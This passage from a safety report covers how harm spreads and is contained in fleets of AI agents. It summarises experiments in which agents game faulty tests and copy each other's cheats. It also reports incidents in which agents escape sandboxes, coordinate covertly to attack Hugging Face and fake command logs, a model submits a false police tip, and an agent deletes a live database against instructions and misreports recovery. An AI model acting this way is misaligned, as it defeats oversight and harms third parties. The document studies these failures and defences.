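When a team of agents fails, the same failure might have happened if the agents had worked alone. *When Safe Agents Fail Together* recommends removing the connection between agents and checking whether the effect remains. Vaid (2026), in *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, made such comparisons in 17 experiments with about 20,000 agent sessions. Reward hacking means getting a passing score by exploiting a flaw in the grading.

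Each agent received a programming problem with one faulty test, which no correct program could pass. Agents had instructions not to write code just to satisfy the tests, and to stop and explain if they could not complete the task. Working alone, 7% of agents cheated. In teams, agents could read their teammates' earlier submissions, which were labeled "accepted" if they had passed the tests. Of the agents who saw an accepted submission that cheated, 94% cheated, compared with 4% of those who saw only honest work.

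Agents also cheated without an example to copy. In the first round, when the shared record was empty, 33% of team members cheated. Vaid traced this to one sentence in the instructions saying that the system accepts code that passes the visible tests. When the instructions included that sentence, 30 of 68 agents working alone cheated, compared with 4 of 68 team members with an empty record when the instructions omitted it.

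Rejecting a cheat gave only partial protection. In one experiment, adding a line saying that an audit had reversed the cheat's acceptance cut copying from 96% to 68%. In another, an AI reviewer read each submission and approved only 1 of 172 cheats, yet 59 of the 172 agents (34%) that then saw a cheat in the record also cheated. The reviewer's miss rate of under 1% measured only whether bad submissions were approved, and other agents could still see the rejected code. Vaid suggests testing whether removing rejected cheats from the record would stop the spread.

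Models responded very differently to seeing an accepted cheat. Claude Opus 5.5 reported the faulty test in all 84 cases and never cheated. Most of the experiments used GPT-5.6 Luna, which was among the most susceptible models, so its rates are a poor estimate for others.

The habit of cheating carried over to new work only while the agent kept its memory of the first task. In the same conversation, 70% of agents that had seen an accepted cheat cheated on a second problem, compared with 32% of those that had seen an empty record. When a fresh agent took over with only the first agent's notes, the figures were 39% and 32%. Starting a new session may therefore prevent much of the harm from spreading.

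### Networks of 256 agents

Vaid also built 12 networks of 256 agents, in which each agent saw the previous code of six neighbours without labels. One planted agent cheated in every round, and 64 planted agents submitted honest code. Agents with at least one cheating neighbour cheated 44% of the time, compared with 2% for the rest. On the first of two problems, the share of cheating agents rose from 11% to 30% over three rounds when the honest agents stayed silent. When the honest agents posted warnings, it reached only 12%.

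These figures show how rough the branching model is. If a cheating agent has six neighbours and each cheats 44% of the time, R appears to be about 2.6, but a rise from 11% to 30% over three rounds is growth of only about 1.4 times per round. One reason for the difference is that several cheating agents often reach the same agent, which can only be counted once.

The planted cheater also cannot explain all the cheating. About 21 of the 191 agents that Vaid had not planted (11%) cheated, but only six agents in each network were neighbours of the planted cheater. Some agents cheated before any neighbour had. In a separate experiment, seeing six honest colleagues fail the faulty test raised cheating from 0% to 14%, so seeing failures may be enough to prompt some agents to cheat. The 44% and 2% are therefore weaker evidence of copying than the experiments in which Vaid decided which agents saw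 a cheat. On the second problem, no agent cheated in any of the 3,055 sessions, so the spread also depends heavily on the task.

The timing of a warning matters too. After a warning from an honest colleague, 20% of agents copied a cheat that had no label, but 82% copied one labelled "accepted". *Mind Viruses* (2026), a study of ideas that agents persuade one another to adopt and pass on, also found that one such idea did not spread to agents that had been warned about such ideas beforehand.

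### Tracing corrupted data with Airlock

Warnings and reviews try to change what agents do. Airlock, the system that Zhan and colleagues tested in the smart home, instead stops the consequences after someone or something has raised an alert. It works in these steps:

1. **Recording who read what.** Agents have no direct access to devices or to one another. Every message, file and command passes through trusted software on their computer, which records it. If an agent doesn't declare which inputs it used, the software assumes that it used everything it received.
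2. **Tracing forward.** An alert identifies a faulty output. Airlock marks that output as tainted, then marks every task that used it, everything those tasks produced and everyone who used that in turn. It takes account of time, so an agent that read a file before the corruption stays unmarked.
3. **Containing the damage.** By default, Airlock applies full quarantine. It pauses every tainted task, removes its ability to act on the outside world and holds its outputs and pending actions.
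4. **Finding a smaller cut.** As an alternative to full quarantine, Airlock can map every route from tainted work to a protected action, such as a lamp command. Each available switch blocks some routes and has a cost in lost healthy work. Airlock looks for the cheapest set of switches that blocks every route, which mathematicians call a minimum cut.

In the smart home, pausing the assistant would protect the lamp but also stop the assistant from answering questions. The minimum cut instead removes only the assistant's permission to control the lamp, because that is less disruptive.

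A switch is useful only if it takes effect before the harmful action. Airlock therefore counts a switch as blocking a route only if:

current time + planning time + time for the switch to take effect < earliest time of the action.

The default settings allow 50 milliseconds for planning and 400 for the switch, so a switch cannot count as protection against a command due in 300 milliseconds, but it can for one due in seven seconds. When the researchers delayed control messages by four seconds, a version that ignored deadlines let a harmful action through in 1 of 12 runs, while the version with deadlines let none through.

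The network keeps running while Airlock makes the cut, so Airlock first blocks more than it needs to. It waits until every computer involved has confirmed the blocks and sent its records up to that point, then lifts any blocks the minimum cut doesn't require. Zhan and colleagues prove that no tainted action reaches a protected device after this confirmation, as long as their assumptions hold. The proof does not cover actions before the confirmation, which typically took about 0.2 seconds in the main tests.

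### The smart home after a late alert

In one set of tests, the alert came 15 seconds after the assistant started using the wrong schedule. By then the assistant had typically sent 7 bad lamp commands, which no response could undo. A separate automation agent was controlling two other devices correctly and never read the schedule. The table gives the average results after the alert.

| Response | Bad lamp commands | Answers based on the wrong schedule | Healthy automation commands |
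|---|---|---|---|
| Do nothing | 13 | 33 | 10 |
| Block the faulty schedule at its source | 13 | 33 | 10 |
| Cut the planner's future connections | 11 | 33 | 10 |
| Block all device commands | 0 | 33 | 0 |
| Stop the planner's whole team | 0 | 0 | 10 |
| Airlock, full quarantine | 0 | 0 | 10 |
| Airlock, minimum cut | 0 | 32.6 | 10 |

When the alert was delayed, blocking the schedule at its source worked no better than doing nothing, because the assistant already had the wrong entry in its memory. When the alert was immediate, the same block prevented every bad command and kept all 45 answers correct. Blocking all device commands protected the lamp but also stopped the healthy automation.

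The minimum cut kept the assistant running, but nearly all its answers were still based on the wrong schedule. The researchers had chosen to protect device commands, not answers. In a system that gives medical advice, wrong answers might cause the most harm, and full quarantine would then be the better choice.

Stopping the planner's team did as well as full quarantine here because the bad data had stayed within that team. In 54 runs of other workflows spread over three sites, stopping the team prevented all further harm in only 15, while both versions of Airlock did so in all 54. Full quarantine kept a median of 83% of the healthy work that was at risk, and the minimum cut kept all of it. Stopping every task downstream of the fault also prevented all further harm in all 54 runs but kept only 38% of the healthy work.

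Most of those workflows used scripted agents. In 161 further runs, language models controlled real lamps and posted room announcements from a shared calendar. Whenever the researchers corrupted a booking, the model that read it used the false information. After the alert, Airlock allowed no wrong protected actions in any of the six model set-ups.

### Airlock's assumptions

These results depend on a correct alert. In the main comparisons, the researchers triggered the alert themselves and identified the true source. In 36 other runs, the alert identified only a later symptom, and the tested systems started containment there. This prevented all further harm in 27 runs. In the other 9, the original fault had also affected a separate branch of work, which containment did not reach.

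Airlock's built-in detectors caught 35 of 36 faults in which an agent exceeded its permissions or resource limits. But a wrong schedule entry exceeds neither, so finding it requires a check on the content or a monitor such as CASPIAN. A false alert can also do damage, because full quarantine could stop the whole fleet if the alert concerns a file that every agent has read.

Zhan and colleagues also assume that no agent deliberately attacks or evades the enforcement. They cover prompt injection only if the deceived agent stays within the recorded channels. An adversary who found an unrecorded connection, like the one between containers in Wu and colleagues' audit, could move data without leaving a trace for Airlock to follow. The trusted base includes the software on each computer, the message system, the central coordinator and the gateway to the devices.

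Fleet size also limits Airlock. With 63 agents, the coordinator fell 52 to 91 seconds behind in reading the records, and only 1 of 22 runs was free of harm after the alert. In those runs, Airlock never wrongly declared the fault contained, but the harmful actions had taken place before their records arrived.

### Fifty buyers and one price alert

A fleet can also suffer a large loss without anything passing between agents. If fifty purchasing agents react to the same price alert, each makes its own decision and R is zero. The alert is a common cause, so tracing data between agents would not limit the total loss.

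Mohammadi and Bindschaedler simulated this case to test their shared account, which reserves part of a common budget before each purchase. They used the fleet from their example, with a cap of $50,000 on each order and a tolerance of $250,000 for the whole company. In normal periods the agents bought occasionally. For 50 of the simulation's 1,000 time steps, the alert made each agent a hundred times more likely to propose a purchase.

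With only separate limits on each agent, the average loss over 300 runs was 2.4 times the company's limit. It was 9.7 times the limit with 200 agents and 48 times with 1,000. With ten agents, the separate limits were sufficient. The loss grows almost in proportion to the number of agents, because a fleet twenty times as large makes about twenty times as many purchases. These multiples assume that the company's limit stays at $250,000, although a company with 1,000 purchasing agents might well accept a larger loss.

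The shared account kept the average loss at about 0.48 times the limit for every fleet size. The account charged 52% of each order's value to the budget, but the average loss was 25%, so a fully used budget corresponds to an average loss of 25/52, or 0.48, of the limit. The drawback is lost business, since the account admitted only 14% of the purchases proposed during the alert and later purchases had to wait until the budget refilled.

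A circuit breaker, which stops all purchases once observed losses reach the limit, did worse. Losses ended at 1.03 times the limit when they were reported to the breaker immediately and at 2.2 times when they were reported 50 steps late. Like revoking an agent after detection, a circuit breaker lets harm continue until the information arrives.

Mohammadi and Bindschaedler also simulated colluding agents that split a $1.5 million transfer into small orders. Separate limits let the whole amount through. The shared account let through $459,000, however finely the agents split the transfer, because it counts the value at risk rather than the number of orders.

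Their evidence that real agents react alike comes from 38,452 recorded runs of two public benchmarks. When agents with different tasks met the same planted instruction, an average of 84% took the same kind of external action. These were separate test runs, not a working fleet, but they support the assumption that one trigger can make many agents act in the same way.

### When the charges are wrong

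Since the shared account limits real losses only if its charges are right, the researchers tested several ways in which they might be wrong:

| Problem with the charges | Runs in which losses exceeded the limit |
|---|---|
| None | 0% |
| Charges are half what they should be | 32% |
| Colluding agents' final transfers are labelled refundable | 77% |
| The alert also cuts the share of value recovered from 75% to 25% | 59% |
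| Same fall in recovery, with higher charges after five steps | 39% |

Halving the charges lets through twice as many purchases. This raises the average loss from 0.48 to about 0.96 times the limit, and some runs exceed the limit by chance. Charging too much is safer but wasteful. At four times the correct charge, the fleet completed only 5% of the value it had proposed.

The fall in recovery is harder to guard against because every charge was correct when the researchers set it. Raising the charges during the alert helps only if it happens almost immediately. In the fifty-step alert, a delay of ten steps was no better than never raising them. In ten steps of the alert, the fifty agents propose about 25 orders, as many as they would in 1,000 steps at the normal rate. Normal demand over 1,000 steps typically fills about 85% of the budget, so most of the budget can be gone before the charges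 rise.

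## What incidents in deployed systems show

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing escaped their isolated environments and broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. The networks, passwords and servers involved were real. Both companies and a team of outside investigators have published accounts of the incident. Four facts about this case and the others below help bound the possible damage: which safeguard failed, what the agent or intruder could then reach, what stopped the damage, and how long it took anyone to notice.

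### One shared service and two kinds of isolation

OpenAI was running ExploitGym, a test in which an agent must exploit a particular flaw in a program and retrieve a hidden code. Each agent had its own sandbox, with no direct internet access and no permitted way to contact the others. But all the agents could install software from a shared package store inside OpenAI's network, and the store could fetch packages from the internet. According to OpenAI's August 2026 technical report, agents exploited previously unknown flaws in the store to send their own requests to the internet. They also used the store to leave messages for one another. The agents' isolation from the internet and from each other both depended on the store, so both failed when it did.

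OpenAI had left out several safeguards that its customers' agents have, because it wanted to measure the models' full capabilities. These included filters against dangerous hacking work and a second model that reviews risky actions. Once the network isolation failed, OpenAI had little left that could prevent an attack.

Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026) examined the incident for METR and Redwood Research, two organisations that study risks from AI, in *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration*. They found that about 1,200 agents used the main message board between 8 and 13 July and sent more than 70,000 messages and files. About 700 of them joined the attack on Hugging Face. OpenAI had launched tens of thousands of agents, so most never took part. About 95% of those involved ran on an unreleased research model and the rest on GPT-5.6 Sol.

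Most of the agents on the board had tasks they could not solve. The test had 898 tasks, including 198 (22%) that no OpenAI model had ever solved, and those 198 made up 93% of the tasks discussed on the board. Agents soon worked out how to calculate the flags without solving the tasks. But they believed the scorer would also read their transcripts to check their method, and Wijk and colleagues conclude that the agents attacked Hugging Face mainly to find clues about the scorer. OpenAI's scorer made no such check, so the attack could not have improved their scores.

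The board worked like the trading forum in the branching model, where every agent can read every post. On 11 July, one agent found a way to read files on a Hugging Face server. The share of active board members taking part in the attack then rose from about 20% to over 90%. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) reports that one agent paused because running code on Hugging Face's systems seemed outside its task, and that another agent then posted "GO" and set a six-minute deadline.

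### Why halting the experiments did not end it

OpenAI had already paused the tests once. Agents first left messages in the package store on 12 May and had reached the internet through it by 26 May. An internal team noticed both at about that time. On 27 June a security alert led responders to the ExploitGym test, but the on-call staff advised them that they did not need to stop it. The agents' heavy use then crashed the store on 4 July.

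The next day, responders discovered that agents had gained administrator access. They took the store offline, revoked credentials, blocked the known flaw and brought up a clean copy, which erased the message board. The tests resumed on 7 July. Agents reached the internet through the new store 47 hours after it came online and had another message board 16 hours later.

The pause failed partly because the repair closed only one route. The agents still shared a store that could contact the internet, and they found another flaw in it. They also still had the unsolvable tasks. The staff leading the response did not know how significant the message board was, although colleagues had seen it in May.

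Erasing the message board could not remove behaviour that training had reinforced in the model. OpenAI had trained the model during the weeks when the board and the internet route were available. Serious cases of unauthorised communication rose sharply in one training run that contributed to the model.

Many of the agents, including the main coordinators of the attack, stopped early on 12 July. Wijk and colleagues think an outside process probably killed them, since so many stopped at once. The others kept working until Hugging Face locked them out on 13 July. Six days later, agents running on a different unreleased model found key material that the earlier agents had left in a readable part of OpenAI's store. They used it to regain administrator access.

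Stopping an agent leaves behind whatever it has saved or created, such as stolen passwords, notes, keys and new accounts. Muruaga's defence had a similar gap between sessions. Tracing tainted data, as Airlock does, could help find these leftovers, but only if the software recorded the channels the agents used.

The clean-up shows how much responders may have to revoke. On 20 July they disabled 311 parts of the store that agents had used for messages and removed 22 administrator accounts that agents had created. By 23 July OpenAI believed it had shut down every workload involving that family of models, but it later found another version still running and shut it down on 29 July.

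### What the agents reached and what held

At Hugging Face, agents ran commands on 41 production servers, took full control of at least one machine and gained administrator-level access to a cluster of others. They downloaded four private code repositories and some internal data. They went from a single server process to administrative access across several clusters in less than 13 hours. noze's *Hugging Face publishes the technical timeline of the intrusion*, a summary of the company's later findings, mentions one shared credential with full administrator rights. With such a credential, the number of separate clusters is a poor guide to how far the damage can spread.

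Some limits on the agents still worked. One agent obtained a server's temporary credentials, but they let it read information only about that server and its own workload, and its wider requests failed. Another agent changed a private code repository and proposed merging the change, but nobody merged it. Agents also took over a customer's container at Modal, a cloud computing company, but did not get into the underlying platform. Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026), published before the company had finished its assessment, reports no evidence of tampering with public models or datasets.

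In at least one case, OpenAI may have been lucky. Agents replaced a trusted software image in its store with one they controlled, and a test machine that started or restarted at the wrong moment could have run the substitute automatically. OpenAI found no evidence that any machine did, but its account doesn't identify a safeguard that would have prevented it.

The agents' narrow aim also limited the damage. According to Wijk and colleagues, activity fell partly because the agents found nothing at Hugging Face that helped them trick the scorer. An intruder who wanted to sell the data or destroy the servers would have had no reason to stop. The same level of access could therefore have allowed much more harm than was recorded.

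### How long detection took

The time to detection depends on which event counts as the start and which counts as detection. The table uses the dates reported by OpenAI and by Wijk and colleagues.

| From | To | Time |
|---|---|---|
| First unintended internet access, 26 May | Alert that led to the full response, 19 July | 54 days |
| Internet access through the rebuilt store, 8 July | The same alert | 11 days |
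| First leak of credentials from Hugging Face's servers, 11 July | Hugging Face locks out the remaining agents, 13 July | About 2 days |
| Hugging Face's public statement, 16 July | OpenAI connects its agents to the intrusion, 20 July | 4 days |
| Alert on 19 July, 12:03 UTC | Responders begin stopping the test, 17:37 UTC | 5 hours 34 minutes |

During the 54 days, staff saw warning signs in late May, on 27 June and on 5 July, but did not recognise what they meant. On 17 July OpenAI even contacted Hugging Face as a customer to ask whether the intrusion had affected OpenAI's data.

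The last row matters most for a damage bound because it covers what happened after an alert. While responders investigated, agents read 956 entries in the service where OpenAI stored passwords and keys, and gained administrator access to a cluster. SentinelAgent revokes access automatically once it detects a violation, but in this incident people had to decide to revoke it, which took more than five hours.

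OpenAI now aims to notify staff within 30 minutes of a monitor flagging something serious, and expects them to pause the activity if they cannot rule out a real problem within another 30 minutes. On 19 July, this schedule would have stopped the agents at about 13:03, if the shutdown itself took no time. According to OpenAI's timeline, the stored passwords were read at 14:43.

Hugging Face detected the intrusion with software that uses language models to sort through security signals. Most of the attack took place over a weekend, and the company has since changed its alerts so that a serious one reaches a responder within minutes on any day. During the investigation, commercial AI models refused to analyse the attack records because the providers' safety filters could not distinguish an investigator from an attacker. Hugging Face used an open model on its own computers instead.

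### How reliable the accounts are

OpenAI says its current monitoring of models' reasoning would have alerted staff more than a day before the agents breached Hugging Face. It also found that the instructions and software used in its products can make agents over 100 times less likely to attack infrastructure during ExploitGym. Both findings are plausible, but OpenAI obtained them after the incident, when it knew what to look for. A hundredfold reduction in attackers might also reduce the harm by much less than a hundredfold. About seven of 700 attackers would remain, and a single agent found and shared the Hugging Face passwords.

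The outside investigation had limits too. Wijk and colleagues spent six days at OpenAI, which set the dates they could examine and could redact confidential information. They were not asked to assess how well the safeguards worked. They had about 1,300 transcripts, too many to read, so they relied heavily on GPT-5.6 Sol to analyse them, although agents using that model had joined the attack. They checked coverage by tracing 100 randomly chosen messages, and estimate that the agents in their dataset produced well over 95% of the board's activity. The counts of agents and messages therefore seem more reliable than the descriptions of what particular agents intended.

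The two accounts are hard to reconcile on one point. OpenAI says it observed attempts to falsify records, but none affected the logs that its graders or monitors see. Wijk and colleagues found at least 96 transcripts in which agents had successfully faked the record of a command or its result, though only in small tests. The two statements may refer to different logs. Either way, an organisation that wants to trace harm afterwards needs records that its agents cannot alter.

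### Anthropic's tests on other people's systems

When Anthropic reviewed transcripts of its own cybersecurity tests, it found three intrusions in which its models had gained access to real systems belonging to three organisations between April and July 2026. OECD's *Anthropic AI Models Breach Security During Testing, Prompting Safety Overhaul* (2026), an entry in a public incident monitor, attributes the intrusions to misconfigured test environments. CyberScoop reported that two of the three organisations had not noticed the intrusions before Anthropic contacted them.

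With the isolation gone, the model's judgement was one of the few safeguards left. Claude Opus 4.7 recognised that its target was real and continued the attack. Claude Mythos 5 saw signs that it was on the open internet but decided it was still in a simulation. An unreleased model stopped once it concluded that the target was real. Three cases are too few to estimate a failure rate, but they are a good reason not to rely on a model's judgement as the last safeguard.

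In October Anthropic reported further unintended actions on real websites, where its models had exploited flaws in outside servers and worked around restrictions to reach paid data. The best-known case happened on 18 July, when Anthropic asked Claude Haiku 4.5 to invent and carry out example tasks on randomly chosen web pages. One page concerned an unsolved murder and included a Philadelphia police tip form. The model used the form to say it might have seen someone matching the description nearby, although the page contained no description.

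Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic* (2026) quotes the company's explanation that the instructions prohibited logging in, creating accounts, entering personal data, buying things and submitting anything destructive, but "did not rule out form submissions". An incomplete list of prohibited action pairs leaves a similar gap. The maximum completed effect, one of OpenAI's three measures, included anything a stranger could submit through a public web form.

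The police department's spam filter stopped the tip before it reached detectives, according to Police1's *AI model submits false tip on Philadelphia Police unsolved homicide case* (2026). Anthropic did not control that filter and could not have counted on it. If the tip had got through, the department might have wasted time on it or questioned an innocent person. The police called the two-month delay in detecting and reporting the tip "unacceptable". Anthropic reported the incident publicly 83 days after the model sent the tip.

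Anthropic has suspended live internet access in all its internal evaluations until it confirms that its monitoring reliably catches such behaviour. Unlike better instructions, the suspension limits the damage even if the model ignores or misreads what it is told. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* also describes a classifier that blocks a model's attempt to escape a test environment before the action runs. The classifier would help with the earlier intrusions, but it may not catch a false statement submitted in an ordinary form, because a model with permission to browse can submit one without escaping.

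### A way in through business software

In an intrusion that became public in October 2026, the security startup Cathedral used AI agents to break into Anthropic's business systems. Cathedral was working under Anthropic's bug bounty programme, which pays researchers for finding flaws. The agents got in through commercial software that Anthropic and other companies use for sales and administration. Abdullahi (2026) reports in *AI Agents Breached Anthropic's Business Systems in 12 Hours, Report Says* that the breach took under 12 hours.

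*前DOGE成员创办的AI初创公司Cathedral称12小时内攻破Anthropic内部系统* (2026), from the Chinese news site 凤凰网, summarises Cathedral's and Anthropic's accounts as reported by the Washington Post. Cathedral's researchers reached meeting records, details of salaries and job offers, and internal conversations about advanced AI models in Anthropic's internal systems. Anthropic says they also reached some business contacts and basic account records, but not customer conversations with its models, AI system code or model weights (the files that contain a trained model).

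Cathedral argues that the intrusion shows how weaknesses in ordinary business software can endanger even the most advanced organisations. Anthropic replies that Cathedral exaggerated the national security implications, broke some of the programme's rules and did not fully disclose what it had done. Cathedral says it followed good research practice and kept its data access to a minimum. Cathedral sells AI security tools, so it benefits from an alarming account, while Anthropic benefits from a reassuring one. Alex Stamos, security chief of the AI company Cognition, reviewed the findings for the newspaper. He considered the problem significant and thought Anthropic could have managed its suppliers better.

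Anthropic also says that Cathedral first spent several days failing to break into Anthropic's own software. If so, the whole attack took longer than 12 hours, and the company's own software resisted longer than its suppliers' software did. But nobody has shown that a barrier between the business systems and the model weights stopped the researchers. They may not have tried to reach the weights, since they say they limited their access.

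Anthropic's monitoring flagged some of the activity before Cathedral reported it, and the company cut off access the same day. It then disabled the affected software until the suppliers confirmed a fix. This response was much faster than the one to the false police tip, but an intruder might still have had time to copy salary records.

### A deleted database and a stolen set of keys

Two cases from 2025 show how much the outcome depends on which safeguards remain after the first one fails. In July, Jason Lemkin, the founder of the software community SaaStr, was building an application with a coding agent from Replit. He had told the agent to make no further changes, but it deleted the live database, which held records on more than 1,200 executives and a similar number of companies.

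The safeguard that failed was an instruction, and the agent had enough access to ignore it. Lemkin was working with the agent at the time and quickly noticed the deletion. The agent told him that restoring the database was impossible, but he tried anyway and it worked, which limited the loss. Replit's chief executive, Amjad Masad, said the deletion should never have been possible and announced an automatic separation between development and live databases. That separation would limit the damage even when an agent ignores instructions, whereas a backup helps only if someone restores it, and a backup cannot undo a leak.

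The other case began with Drift, a chat agent that the software firm Salesloft provides for company websites. Drift held access tokens, digital keys that let it read its customers' records in Salesforce, a sales database. Intruders stole these tokens. The threat intelligence group at Google, which sells security services, reported that the intruders began using the tokens to copy data on 8 August 2025 and continued until at least 18 August. It said more than 700 organisations were potentially affected.

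Salesloft and Salesforce revoked the tokens on 20 August, 12 days after the data thefts began. Salesloft's later investigation found that intruders had been in its code repository between March and June, so the first entry went unnoticed for months. Revoking the tokens could not recover the copied records, some of which contained passwords and keys to other systems. Cloudflare, an internet services company, found 104 of its own access tokens in the stolen data and replaced them all.

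The intruders also tried to use a stolen token to open the Salesforce records of Okta, which sells software for managing logins. The attempt failed because Okta accepted connections only from approved network addresses. Okta had lost the same safeguard as the other customers, the secrecy of the token, but the address restriction did not depend on that secrecy and prevented any loss by this route. Okta has a commercial interest in telling this story, but the mechanism is simple and other companies could have used it.

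### How many actions are irreversible

Incidents are weak evidence of what agents normally do. Anthropic tried to measure this in *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) by using Claude to classify actions that agents took through its public API. About 80% of the actions came from agents that appeared to have at least one safeguard, such as limited permissions or human approval. About 73% of the actions appeared to involve a person in some way, and 0.8% appeared irreversible.

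A share of 0.8% is 8,000 actions in every million. An email to one customer counts the same in this figure as a transfer of a company's savings, and the figure may also miss harm that comes from combining actions. The 80% figure relies on a model that inferred the safeguards from the records it could see. Finding a safeguard does not show that it would work, or that anything else would limit the damage if it failed.

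### What incident records leave out

Public incident counts depend on how people define an incident. The OECD monitor has a single entry, with an AI-generated summary, for Anthropic's intrusions into three organisations. The Hugging Face attack could count as one incident, as 700 misbehaving agents or as a series of separate break-ins. Turning any of these counts into a rate would also require knowing how many agents ran under similar conditions and caused no harm.

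Many failures go unnoticed. Two of the three organisations whose systems Anthropic's models entered learned of it only because Anthropic told them, which a criminal would not have done. Companies also choose what to publish, and they are more likely to investigate when an outsider has already found the problem.

The largest gap in incident records is failures that a second safeguard catches. Suppose that in one company 1,000 attacks a year get past an injection filter, and a permission gateway stops 990 of them. In another company only ten attacks get past the filter, and the gateway stops none. Each company records ten incidents in which both safeguards failed, so nobody could tell from the incidents alone that the first gateway is 99% effective and the second is useless.

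Incident records cannot show how strongly the failures of two layers are correlated, because they include only the cases in which both failed. Unlike Yang's experiment, a deployed system often stops at the first refusal, so nobody learns what the later layers would have done. To measure the correlation, companies would have to log each layer's decision separately, including on actions that another layer had already blocked.

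A few contained failures do become public. Okta described a blocked attempt to use its stolen token because hundreds of other companies had suffered from the same theft. Anthropic searched its recent internal evaluations and found several misconfigured sandboxes that models had used, but none led to a compromise of outside systems.
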